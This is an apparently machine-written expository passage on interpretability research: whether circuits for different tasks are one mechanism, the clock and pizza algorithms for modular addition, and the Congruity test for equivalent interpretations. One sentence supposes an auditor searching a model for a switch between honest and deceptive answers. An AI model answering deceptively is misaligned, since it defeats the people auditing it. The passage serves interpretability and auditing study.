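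The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Better evidence is that the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the names circuit predicts. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works in both tasks, even though the model uses it well in only one.

Other tasks overlapped less. A circuit for comparing years shared four of its 18 components with the colours circuit and three with the names circuit. The overlap between the names and colours tasks also shrank in larger models. They shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL were movers or negative movers in both tasks. XL seems to handle the two tasks separately if we compare which heads matter most, but the tasks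 still have a step in common if we compare what the heads do.

### Different circuits for the same task

The overlap between two tasks' circuits means little unless we know how much circuits vary within one task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for different versions of the same task had an average connection overlap of 0.30 to 0.66.

Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how a model handles different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the names task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the prompt introduced the receiver or the giver first. In a small Pythia model, they fell into more groups, depending on the prompt's wording.

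The same mover head copies the name in both of GPT-2 Small's groups, but it finds the name differently in each. When the receiver comes second, four earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a pair. When the receiver comes first, the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe these signals, so they treat the descriptions as suggestive. They also didn't test whether the circuit for one order works on the other.

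Other variation comes from the search itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that the circuit can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same source or rephrase them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits found from random resamples of the same data had an average overlap of 0.56.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real differences from noise. They had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, varying only how common the words were in the training data. They ran three circuit searches per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

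Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Repeated searches within one band gave circuits that differed almost as much, with overlaps only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently.

They then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the connections that all the bands shared. These extra connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. If they did something special for rare words, they should have helped little with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

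Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the bands share one computation. They also copied the model's internal state from a run on one band into a run on another, and in the four larger models the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. But the copying worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so this result shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, not that they find it in the same way. The evidence from the added connections is stronger, although it can't rule out differences inside a component or between positions in the text.

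### Changing the unit and the threshold

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the most important 10% of units. They then defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples.

When circuits were made of whole components, a median of 89% of each example's circuit belonged to the circuit for its task, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When circuits were made of neurons, the median overlap was 4%, but removing a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than removing another's. A task therefore looks like one mechanism shared with unrelated tasks when judged by whole components, but at the level of neurons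 it looks separate from other tasks and its own examples hardly look alike.

Size may not be the only reason for this contrast. The neuron circuits can't include attention heads, which may be why removing the one for the names task had no effect on that task. In some models, the component circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks, and removing several whole blocks may damage performance on almost any task.

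Learned features are another possible unit. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, hoping each feature will represent one thing. Li and Subramani tried this in only one model and found that features, much like neurons, were specific to tasks but varied a lot between examples.

Franco and colleagues compare directions, which can separate signals that pass through the same component. They split the weights that control where a head attends into simple pieces that sum to the original weights. Each piece picks out a direction in the activations that the head reads, so their unit is also a small component of the model's parameters. They count two connections as the same only if both join the same components along the same direction. When they tested a multilingual model on the names task in four languages, it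 used the same components, but some of the signals between them differed by language. A French circuit and an English one would therefore overlap more if we compared heads than if we compared directions.

If two circuits use the same attention head for different purposes, we can see the difference only by comparing units smaller than a head. Smaller units don't necessarily lower the overlap between the circuits, though, because parts with different roles can still produce the same result.

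The threshold for including a part also affects overlap, because larger circuits share more parts by chance. Two circuits that each contain a random 2% of a network's parts would have an expected overlap of about 0.01. If each contained 30%, the expected overlap would be about 0.18, and at 100% it would be 1. We should therefore compare a reported overlap with the overlap expected by chance for circuits of that size. A stricter rule about recurrence lowers the measured overlap. When Li and Subramani counted only components that appeared in every example of a task, the average share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit fell to 38.5%.

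The method for scoring importance can affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared two scoring methods. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average component overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Functional tests may be more stable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues changed their threshold enough to make circuits two or three times larger or smaller, the share of the benefit that carried over to other bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

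### A switch, two mechanisms or no boundary?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case where they expected two mechanisms. They trained ten small networks on prompts that began with one of two cues. Under one cue, the network had to find an earlier copy of a token and output the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLP blocks from those layers did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules had a connection overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their size and 0.79 between repeated searches for the same rule. Connections found in only one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

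Changing the cue changes the rule, so these networks contain a switch. But we can't use the switch to decide whether there is one mechanism or two, because we could describe any two procedures as one by writing "if the cue is 1, do this, otherwise do that". The answer depends on how much of the computation the two settings share.

The case for one mechanism with a switch is strongest when changing one internal variable changes the behaviour while the other parts keep doing the same jobs. We should be able to copy those parts' values between the two settings and get the result that a single algorithm predicts. Damage to the shared parts should also affect both behaviours similarly. In the network with the "up" and "down" cues, A and B pass the copying test, so finding the larger and smaller numbers is one mechanism under either cue. C and D are harder to classify because their values don't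 transfer, even though their operations stay the same.

If two mechanisms share parts, by contrast, researchers should be able to disable each behaviour without harming the other, and the parts found only in one circuit should not help the other. Separate damage alone might only distinguish two parts of one mechanism, like a car's brakes and engine. The evidence is stronger if each circuit can also produce its own behaviour without the parts that only the other uses, as in the six networks above. Researchers should also check for backup components, because a behaviour may survive the damage only by switching to another path.

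A third possibility is that the network has no natural boundary between mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that every network has one true division into parts. They point out that sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations into more or fewer features, depending on the settings the researcher chooses. They think we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the network for a given purpose.

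This view gains support for a pair of circuits if the verdict keeps changing as we vary the unit, the threshold and the way we remove parts. It also gains support if damage to the second behaviour grows gradually as we remove more of the first circuit, with no clear point at which shared parts begin. Li and Subramani's results fit this pattern for many tasks. The view is less plausible for the six networks with two rules, where removing parts, comparing connections and testing each circuit on the other rule all give the same answer.

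We can often make progress by asking about one step instead of a whole circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, the evidence supports a single mechanism for copying one of several options, which the names and colours tasks both use. The model steers this mechanism away from a repeated name in the first task and towards the right object in the second. We can't decide from the 78% overlap whether to call the two whole circuits one mechanism, but we can still predict that damaging the mover heads will probably hurt both tasks. An auditor looking for a switch between honest and deceptive answers would likewise need to know which steps come after the switch and whether both kinds of answer use them.

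## Are the two known solutions to modular addition one mechanism or two?

Small networks that do modular addition are among the most closely studied in interpretability, but researchers disagree about how many mechanisms they use. In 2023, one group reported that networks solve the task using two algorithms, the "clock" and the "pizza". In 2025, another group argued that the two are the same. Both groups studied the same kinds of network, so we can work out how much of the dispute is about facts and how much is about the level of description.

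The task is to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. We do this with *p* = 12 when we say that five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Most of the experiments below use *p* = 59, so 40 + 30 is 11, and there are 59² = 3,481 possible questions. The network scores each possible answer *c*, from 0 to 58, and outputs the one with the highest score.

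### Numbers on a circle

A network represents each number by a list of values called an embedding. The embeddings are random at first, but after training they often form circles when we plot them in the right two dimensions. The number *a* then sits at the point

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*.

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency, and it sets how far round we move when we add 1. If *k* is 1, the numbers are in their usual order, like the hours on a clock face. If *k* is 17, adding 1 moves us 17/59 of the way round, so 0 is far from 1 but next to 7. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

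### The clock

We can add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, and two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

These are the coordinates of *a* + *b* on the circle. We don't need a separate step to find the remainder, because adding 59 brings us back to the same point. To score a possible answer *c*, the network multiplies these coordinates by those of *c* and adds the results:

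cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin *wc* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

The clock has to multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Attention can do this because an attention head multiplies the information it copies from one position by a weight that depends on the tokens. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the clock in a small transformer, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it.

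### The pizza

The pizza averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Their sum determines which line through the centre it lies on, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices.

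The network still has to get from the midpoint to the answer. The line is at only half the angle needed, and the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, because cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) can be negative. Absolute values solve both problems. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is within about 0.17 of cos 2*t*, so the subtraction roughly doubles the angle and gives the same result on either side of the centre. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |*z*| = max(0, *z*) + max(0, −*z*).

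Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, the subtraction gives approximately |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The network then scores *c* as the clock does, and gets approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. Real networks use more neurons than this derivation requires. One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle.

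### Why one circle is not enough

Suppose a pizza network uses only the lowest frequency, *k* = 1, and must add 30 and 0. These numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is almost at the centre. The extra factor is |cos(30π/59)|, or about 0.03. The right answer, 30, scores 0.0266, and its neighbours, 29 and 31, score only 0.00015 less, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

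The clock doesn't have this weakness, but with one circle it also scores the right answer only slightly above its neighbours, at 1 versus 0.994. Adding circles widens the gap because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44 weighted equally, the clock's total is 3 for the right answer and at most 1.94 for any other.

For the pizza, extra circles also help because inputs that produce a weak signal on one circle can produce a stronger one on another. Zhong and colleagues' main pizza network relied mostly on those same three frequencies. For the inputs 30 and 0, its three factors are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. With the circles weighted equally, the formula gives the right answer a total of 0.91 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.70. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares this to a majority vote, in which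 neurons with different frequencies and phases each give a biased result, but the biases mostly cancel when the network adds the results.

The pizza network also had three "accompanying" circles at double the main frequencies. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on its accompanying circle, so the accompanying circle works best for the pairs on which the main circle fails. The accompanying circles seem to matter mainly during training. On their own, they gave the finished network an accuracy of only 16.7%.

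### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed every attention weight at the same value, so attention could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. Both networks got every answer right.

Zhong and colleagues first tested how a score changes when they slightly alter the embedding of *a* or of *b*. In the pizza, altering either has the same effect, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. In the clock, the effect of altering *a* depends on the coordinates of *b*, and vice versa, so the effects usually differ. The average alignment between the two effects, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction, was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the ordinary one. The 0.99 is not very surprising, because constant attention passes on only the sum, apart from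 one direct path for the second token.

Another test, "distance irrelevance", measures how much the score of the right answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. It divides the typical variation in this score among pairs with the same difference by the variation among all pairs, so the result is 0 if the difference fully determines the score. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

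After all but one circle was removed from the embeddings, the constant-attention network failed completely at certain differences between *a* and *b*, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On single circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

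These results are good evidence that the two networks produce their scores differently, but weaker evidence that the ordinary network runs a pure clock. Its scores on a single circle varied with the sum *a* + *b*, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step becomes imprecise when they remove the other circles.

### Networks in between

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention weights mixed constant and ordinary attention. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, perhaps because width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

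The type of attention didn't always determine the algorithm. After several attempts, the researchers trained a wide network with fully ordinary attention that passed both tests for a pizza, with scores of 0.995 and 0.156. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. The researchers also suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. We could call a hybrid two mechanisms running in parallel, but its circles all contribute to the same output scores.

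The sharp switch applies only to networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% met this condition, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. So asking whether there are one or two mechanisms may leave out most of the trained networks.

"The Clock and the Pizza" defines a pizza more broadly than the derivation above suggests. It identifies a pizza by the extra factor in the scores rather than by a particular circuit, because many symmetric combinations of the two embeddings produce such a factor. This definition compares networks by the formula for their scores, and at that level of detail two quite different circuits can both be pizzas.

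### A common algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) uses a coarser description, which comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders when divided by smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

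This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime. But each circle can still narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on it. On the circle with frequency 17, one such group is 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. Other circles group the numbers differently, and with enough circles only the right answer fits every group well. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem and argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all use it.

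Much of their evidence concerns individual neurons. They found that before the ReLU, a first-layer neuron usually computes a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency:

cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) + cos(*wb* + *φ*₂).

The phases *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ set where each wave peaks. This formula fitted the first layer well in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100%, although for later layers of transformers, the fit also had to include waves in *a* + *b*, as in the clock.

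The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *p*, in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues also prove that logarithmically many frequencies are enough. For *p* = 59, their formula implies that five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. But the proof adds up clock scores, without the pizza's extra factor, so it doesn't directly establish how many frequencies a pizza needs.

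The Chinese remainder theorem describes the networks only loosely. With a modulus of 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, networks preferred frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups, as the theorem suggests. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not.

McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can be very different at a lower level. They compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their list of places to visit differently. So far, their claim is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results. If we know that a network uses the shared algorithm, we can rule out a memorised table of sums, but we can't tell whether the network multiplies or averages.

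### A common shape

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur naturally, and that networks with ordinary attention also average.

Their argument starts from the formula for a first-layer neuron. If the two phases are equal, we can rewrite it as

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*.

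The expressions in brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. All the neurons with that frequency therefore depend on *a* and *b* only through the midpoint, and their joint states form a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons carry all four coordinates of *a* and *b*, and the states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither shape is the circle that the clock would produce.

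They tested this on the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the group of neurons they plotted from each network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the states formed a disc. In both networks the neurons were most active when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with pizzas.

They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs were mostly close to *a* = *b*. The distributions of pairs for the two kinds differed by about 0.02 to 0.03 on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. Both differed much more, by 0.17 to 0.21, from the distribution for a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them.

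That side-by-side network forms a torus. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this arrangement can work. A layer of ReLU neurons with independent phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the layer grows.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the shapes in deeper networks by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. They trained 100 networks of each kind with one, two and three layers. Both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs in the first layer, and discs or circles in later layers. The side-by-side networks formed a torus first and then a circle.

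By this count, the clock and pizza networks both have the shape of a disc, and the side-by-side network has the shape of a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still group all three together, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc. But this projection discards information, so *a* and *b* can no longer be varied separately. If we call two representations the same whenever one is a projection of the other, we should expect to find few differences.

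### How far the shape settles it

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a strong case that the published clock network is less of a pure clock than it seemed, but a weaker case that it works the same way as the pizza network.

Some of their own evidence counts against it. On the test that compares the effects of altering *a* and *b*, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.78, on the same type of scale as before, and each differed from the side-by-side network by at least 1.24. They conclude that the transformers are very close on every measure, but 0.78 is hard to describe as close. The difference of 0.21 between the transformers on distance irrelevance supports that conclusion better.

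They also point out that neither test always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. This isn't a problem for Zhong and colleagues, who had already found a pizza in a network with ordinary attention. An average over all networks with ordinary attention can hide whether some of them behave like clocks, which is what matters here.

A few first-layer neurons in the ordinary transformers carried waves in *a* + *b*, which require multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore describe attention as a weak non-linearity. In these transformers, the output of attention also reaches the scores directly, bypassing the neurons, so comparing only the neurons could miss some of the multiplication. We could test how much the multiplication matters by removing the multiplied terms from the output of attention and measuring how the scores change.

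In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues state that the clock and the pizza are "not distinct" and that both kinds of transformer contain pizza neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions later. If they are right, the clock and the pizza may be better names for two steps than for two kinds of network, with different networks combining the steps in different proportions. Both descriptions remain in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues for showing that the task has several algorithms, and McCracken and colleagues for unifying them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes the networks' scores with the clock formula alone.

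### What an intervention would change

The idealised clock and pizza algorithms respond differently to an interchange intervention. Suppose each has one circle with *k* = 1. We run each on 15 and 15, but replace the combined point with the one from a run on 30 and 0, which also add up to 30. In the clock, the two points are identical, so nothing changes. In the pizza, the point moves almost to the centre and the score for 30 falls from 1 to about 0.03, but that is still the highest score, so the answer stays the same.

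If we compare only answers, the clock and the pizza both implement an algorithm that finds the sum on the circle and then reads it off. They don't match when we compare scores. The pizza's midpoint also carries information about the difference between *a* and *b* that the clock's point lacks, so the ideal algorithms differ whichever maps we allow.

Both solutions add by combining several circles, and some readers need to know only that. Predicting which sums will fail when a network loses a circle also requires knowing how strongly its scores depend on the difference between the inputs. That dependence varies by degree in real networks, so it makes more sense to report its measured value than to choose one of the two names.

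| Description | One or two? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | One | Both give the right answer for all 3,481 pairs. |
| Abstract algorithm | One | Both place numbers on several circles and combine what each circle implies about the answer. |
| Formula for the scores | Two, with cases in between | The pizza has a factor that depends on *a* − *b*, and the clock does not. Trained networks show this dependence to different degrees. |
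| Topology of representations | One in the first layer of most trained networks, two for the ideal algorithms | Trained networks of both kinds mostly form discs there. The ideal clock forms a circle after combining its inputs, and the ideal pizza forms a disc. |
| Weights | Two | The weights differ, as they would for two clocks trained from different starting points. |

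## Can sameness be measured before the mechanism is described?

Researchers could argue about whether the clock and the pizza are the same mechanism because they had already worked out, neuron by neuron, how the networks add. For most networks, nobody has done this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing the algorithm. If the test works, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one that matches it.

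### Comparing all the ways to build an algorithm

Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a simpler causal model that abstracts a network's circuit, and any network it abstracts is one of its implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of either is also an implementation of the other. This lets us compare networks instead of descriptions. It is hard to say how far "sort the list" is from "look for repeats", but we can measure distances between networks' numerical activations.

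The definition would be useless if it required only one shared implementation, because we could build one for any two networks that have the same behaviour. For example, a network with four hidden neurons can run the match network and the mismatch network side by side and average their outputs. Each half, taken with its own output before the averaging, still follows its own algorithm, so the combined network implements both.

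Requiring two networks to share every implementation is still not enough if we don't fix the level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove in an appendix that if the networks only have to match at some level, having the same interpretation reduces to having the same behaviour. One reason is that if we ignore everything between input and output, the same one-step model describes any two networks that behave the same.

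Spare variables, which affect nothing, cause a less obvious problem. A real number has endless digits, so one variable can store several others, roughly by interleaving their digits so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. If two circuits each have a spare variable, we can pack the working variables of each into the spare variable of the other. This gives a one-to-one translation between the circuits, however differently they work, as long as their outputs agree. Most networks have a spare variable, and we can always add one.

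Sun and Toneva therefore fix the variables and the class of allowed maps in advance and accept that the answer will depend on those choices.

Real networks rarely match exactly, so they also define a distance between interpretations. Suppose we could place networks on a line, with the implementations of interpretation A at 0, 1 and 2, and those of B at 1, 2 and 5. The distance between A and B is 3, because the implementation at 5 is 3 away from the nearest implementation of A, and none of the others is that far from the other set. (Mathematicians call this the Hausdorff distance.)

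An interpretation's "interpretive compression" is the largest distance between any two of its implementations, which is 2 for A and 4 for B. Compression is zero if the interpretation is the whole circuit and we allow only one map, because then only that circuit implements it. Compression is largest if the interpretation specifies only the output for each input, or if we allow every map.

### How Congruity works

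Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows:

1. Make two variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Take one variant of the first model. Check whether its sibling (the other variant of that model) is at least as close to it as a variant of the second model is.
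4. Do the same starting from the second model.
5. Repeat this many times. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of rounds in which the sibling was at least as close, starting from the first and second model respectively. The score is 1 − |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1|.

The distance between two variants is the larger of two errors, one from the linear map that best predicts the first variant's activations from the second's, and the other from the best linear map in the reverse direction. If the models have the same interpretation, siblings should be closer about half the time, so both shares are about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If siblings are always closer, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

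The task with two pairs of objects shows why the variants matter. Suppose networks P and Q both store three bits in a hidden layer: whether the first pair is equal, whether the second pair is equal, and whether those two bits are the same. P computes its output by comparing the first two bits and doesn't use the third, while Q copies its output from the third and doesn't use the first two. P and Q have identical hidden activations on every input, so we can't tell them apart by comparing the activations of the intact models.

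Congruity can separate P and Q because their idle bits differ. We replace each network's idle bits with their values on randomly chosen inputs. Two variants of P still agree on the first two bits, and two variants of Q still agree on the third. But a variant of P and a variant of Q no longer share any bit, and no linear map can compute from the two equality bits whether the pairs match. Variants of the same network are therefore closer to each other than to variants of the other network, so the score is 0. This score is right if we care about which bits each network uses.

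The formula can also fail because it adds the two shares. Suppose the first model's variants are all 0.1 apart, the second model's are all 1.4 apart, and every variant of one is 1 away from every variant of the other. Variants of the first model are always closer to their siblings than to the other model's variants, and variants of the second never are. The shares are therefore 1 and 0, and the score is a perfect 1, even though the two groups are easy to distinguish. Reporting *p*₁ and *p*₂ separately would reveal such cases.

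### Six ways to check a list

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on a task whose algorithms they knew. A network receives ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, and has to determine whether every number appears exactly once. They wrote six methods. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

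The researchers compiled each method into a transformer, then trained 100 other networks for each method to reproduce its internal steps. These 600 networks had two to six layers, varied widely in size, and were all at least 96% accurate.

Networks built from the same method had high congruity. The four sorting methods averaged 0.43 among themselves, while comparisons between sorting and counting methods averaged 0.01. If the 0.43 includes each method's comparison with itself, which should score close to 1, pairs of different sorting methods averaged only about 0.24. An intermediate score makes sense because these methods share their first step and differ afterwards.

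This is good evidence that Congruity can detect the same algorithm in networks of different sizes. But it is an easier test than most real comparisons, because the 100 networks for each method were trained to match the same compiled transformer. Two networks that learn the same algorithm independently may store its variables in less similar ways.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

The next test used the indirect object task. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium solve it the same way, and that the Pythia models share a different solution across a wide range of sizes. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads gave when the two names in the sentence were swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

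Average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the circuit studies, but every pair of models thought to use different algorithms also came from different families. The families differ in training data and architecture, so the low score might reflect those differences instead. To separate the two explanations, we would need models from one family that solve the task differently, or models from different families that solve it the same way.

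Two pairs did not fit the pattern. Pythia-160M had unexpectedly high Congruity with GPT-2 Medium, and so did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Similar size can't be the reason, because Pythia-160M is closer in size to GPT-2 Small, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 Medium. Sun and Toneva say the cause is unclear, but suggest that the heads that copy the name may represent it in similar ways. These pairs could be false positives, or they could share a step that was not identified as important in the circuit studies. We can't tell which without examining the circuits, and Congruity was meant to make that unnecessary.

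### Two tasks in one model

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2. In one, the prompt contains examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb", and the model gives the part of speech of a new word. The other is next-word prediction on 100 sentences from the web. They expected the model to use similar processes for identifying parts of speech and for predicting tokens that depend mainly on grammar.

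Congruity with the part-of-speech task was 0.48 for all tokens together. The scores for articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from this. Sentence-ending marks such as full stops scored higher, as did closing brackets and quotation marks, with medium-sized differences. Opening brackets and punctuation in general showed only small differences.

The pattern is plausible, but the baseline of 0.48 makes single scores hard to interpret. The baseline is higher than the average score among the four sorting methods, although predicting an arbitrary word and naming a part of speech seem less alike than two ways of checking a sorted list. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean something different in each experiment, so we should compare scores only within the same set-up.

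### What the proofs guarantee

Sun and Toneva support the method with bounds that relate the distance between two interpretations to the distance between the networks' activations. The upper bound adds the compression of each interpretation, the distance between the activations, and several error terms, which cover how much the models' outputs differ, how well the activations reflect the circuit, and how well each layer's activations and the output predict each other.

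The bound is loose when compression is large. On the line above, both interpretations have an implementation at 1, so the distance between that pair is zero. The bound adds the width of each set to this distance, giving 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, twice the true distance of 3. Sun and Toneva expect substantial compression in their list-checking networks, because the larger ones contain many parts that the algorithm doesn't need.

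The error terms can also be large. They are small only if a linear map can recover each layer's activations from the output. This is impossible whenever a layer contains information that the output lacks, as the match network's hidden layer does.

The lower bound is meant to show that if two networks' activations are far apart, their interpretations must be too. It equals the distance between the activations minus the error terms, divided by a positive number. But a lemma in the same appendix proves that this distance is never greater than the sum of those error terms. The lower bound is therefore never above zero, which makes it uninformative, since a distance can't be negative.

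A third result, about how often siblings will be closer in Congruity, includes a margin that we can choose freely. As printed, it implies that siblings are always at least as close if the margin is large enough, even when the two models have the same interpretation and the true proportion is one half. The proof works only if the distance between the interpretations exceeds the first one's compression by at least twice the margin. With that condition added, the result is reasonable, but it covers only interpretations that are far apart compared with the spread of their implementations.

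Sun and Toneva say that similarity of representations is necessary and sufficient to characterise interpretive equivalence. Their bounds don't establish this, so the main evidence for Congruity comes from the experiments.

### Choices that remain

We don't have to describe the algorithm to run Congruity, but we do have to know which parts of each model are unimportant. Sun and Toneva say this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because we can score components one at a time. Scoring them that way is risky when a model has backup heads, because altering two heads that each look unimportant alone could change how the model solves the task. In the names experiment, the researchers also relied on circuits from the same earlier studies that they used to check the result, so the check is not fully independent.

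The score also depends on how much we alter. If we change only a few minor heads, each model's variants will be nearly identical, so a variant's closest match will always be a sibling, and even two networks with the same algorithm will score near 0. Larger changes spread the variants out and can raise the score. Sun and Toneva accept that the choice of alterations determines the level at which Congruity compares interpretations. We therefore still choose a grain when we decide which changes to a network leave its mechanism the same.

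Whether a distance separates two circuits also depends on which maps it allows. A linear distance separates the circuits M and M* because no linear map translates one into the other, but a distance that allowed any one-to-one map would not separate them. Sun and Toneva say their framework could use more complex maps, but it would then face the same problem as causal abstraction with unrestricted maps.

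The formal definition of the linear distance excludes maps that stretch the activations, so the match network is at distance zero from its reordered copy but not from its rescaled copy, where one neuron's activation is twice as large. An ordinary linear regression allows stretching and would put both copies at distance zero.

### Is a simpler comparison enough?

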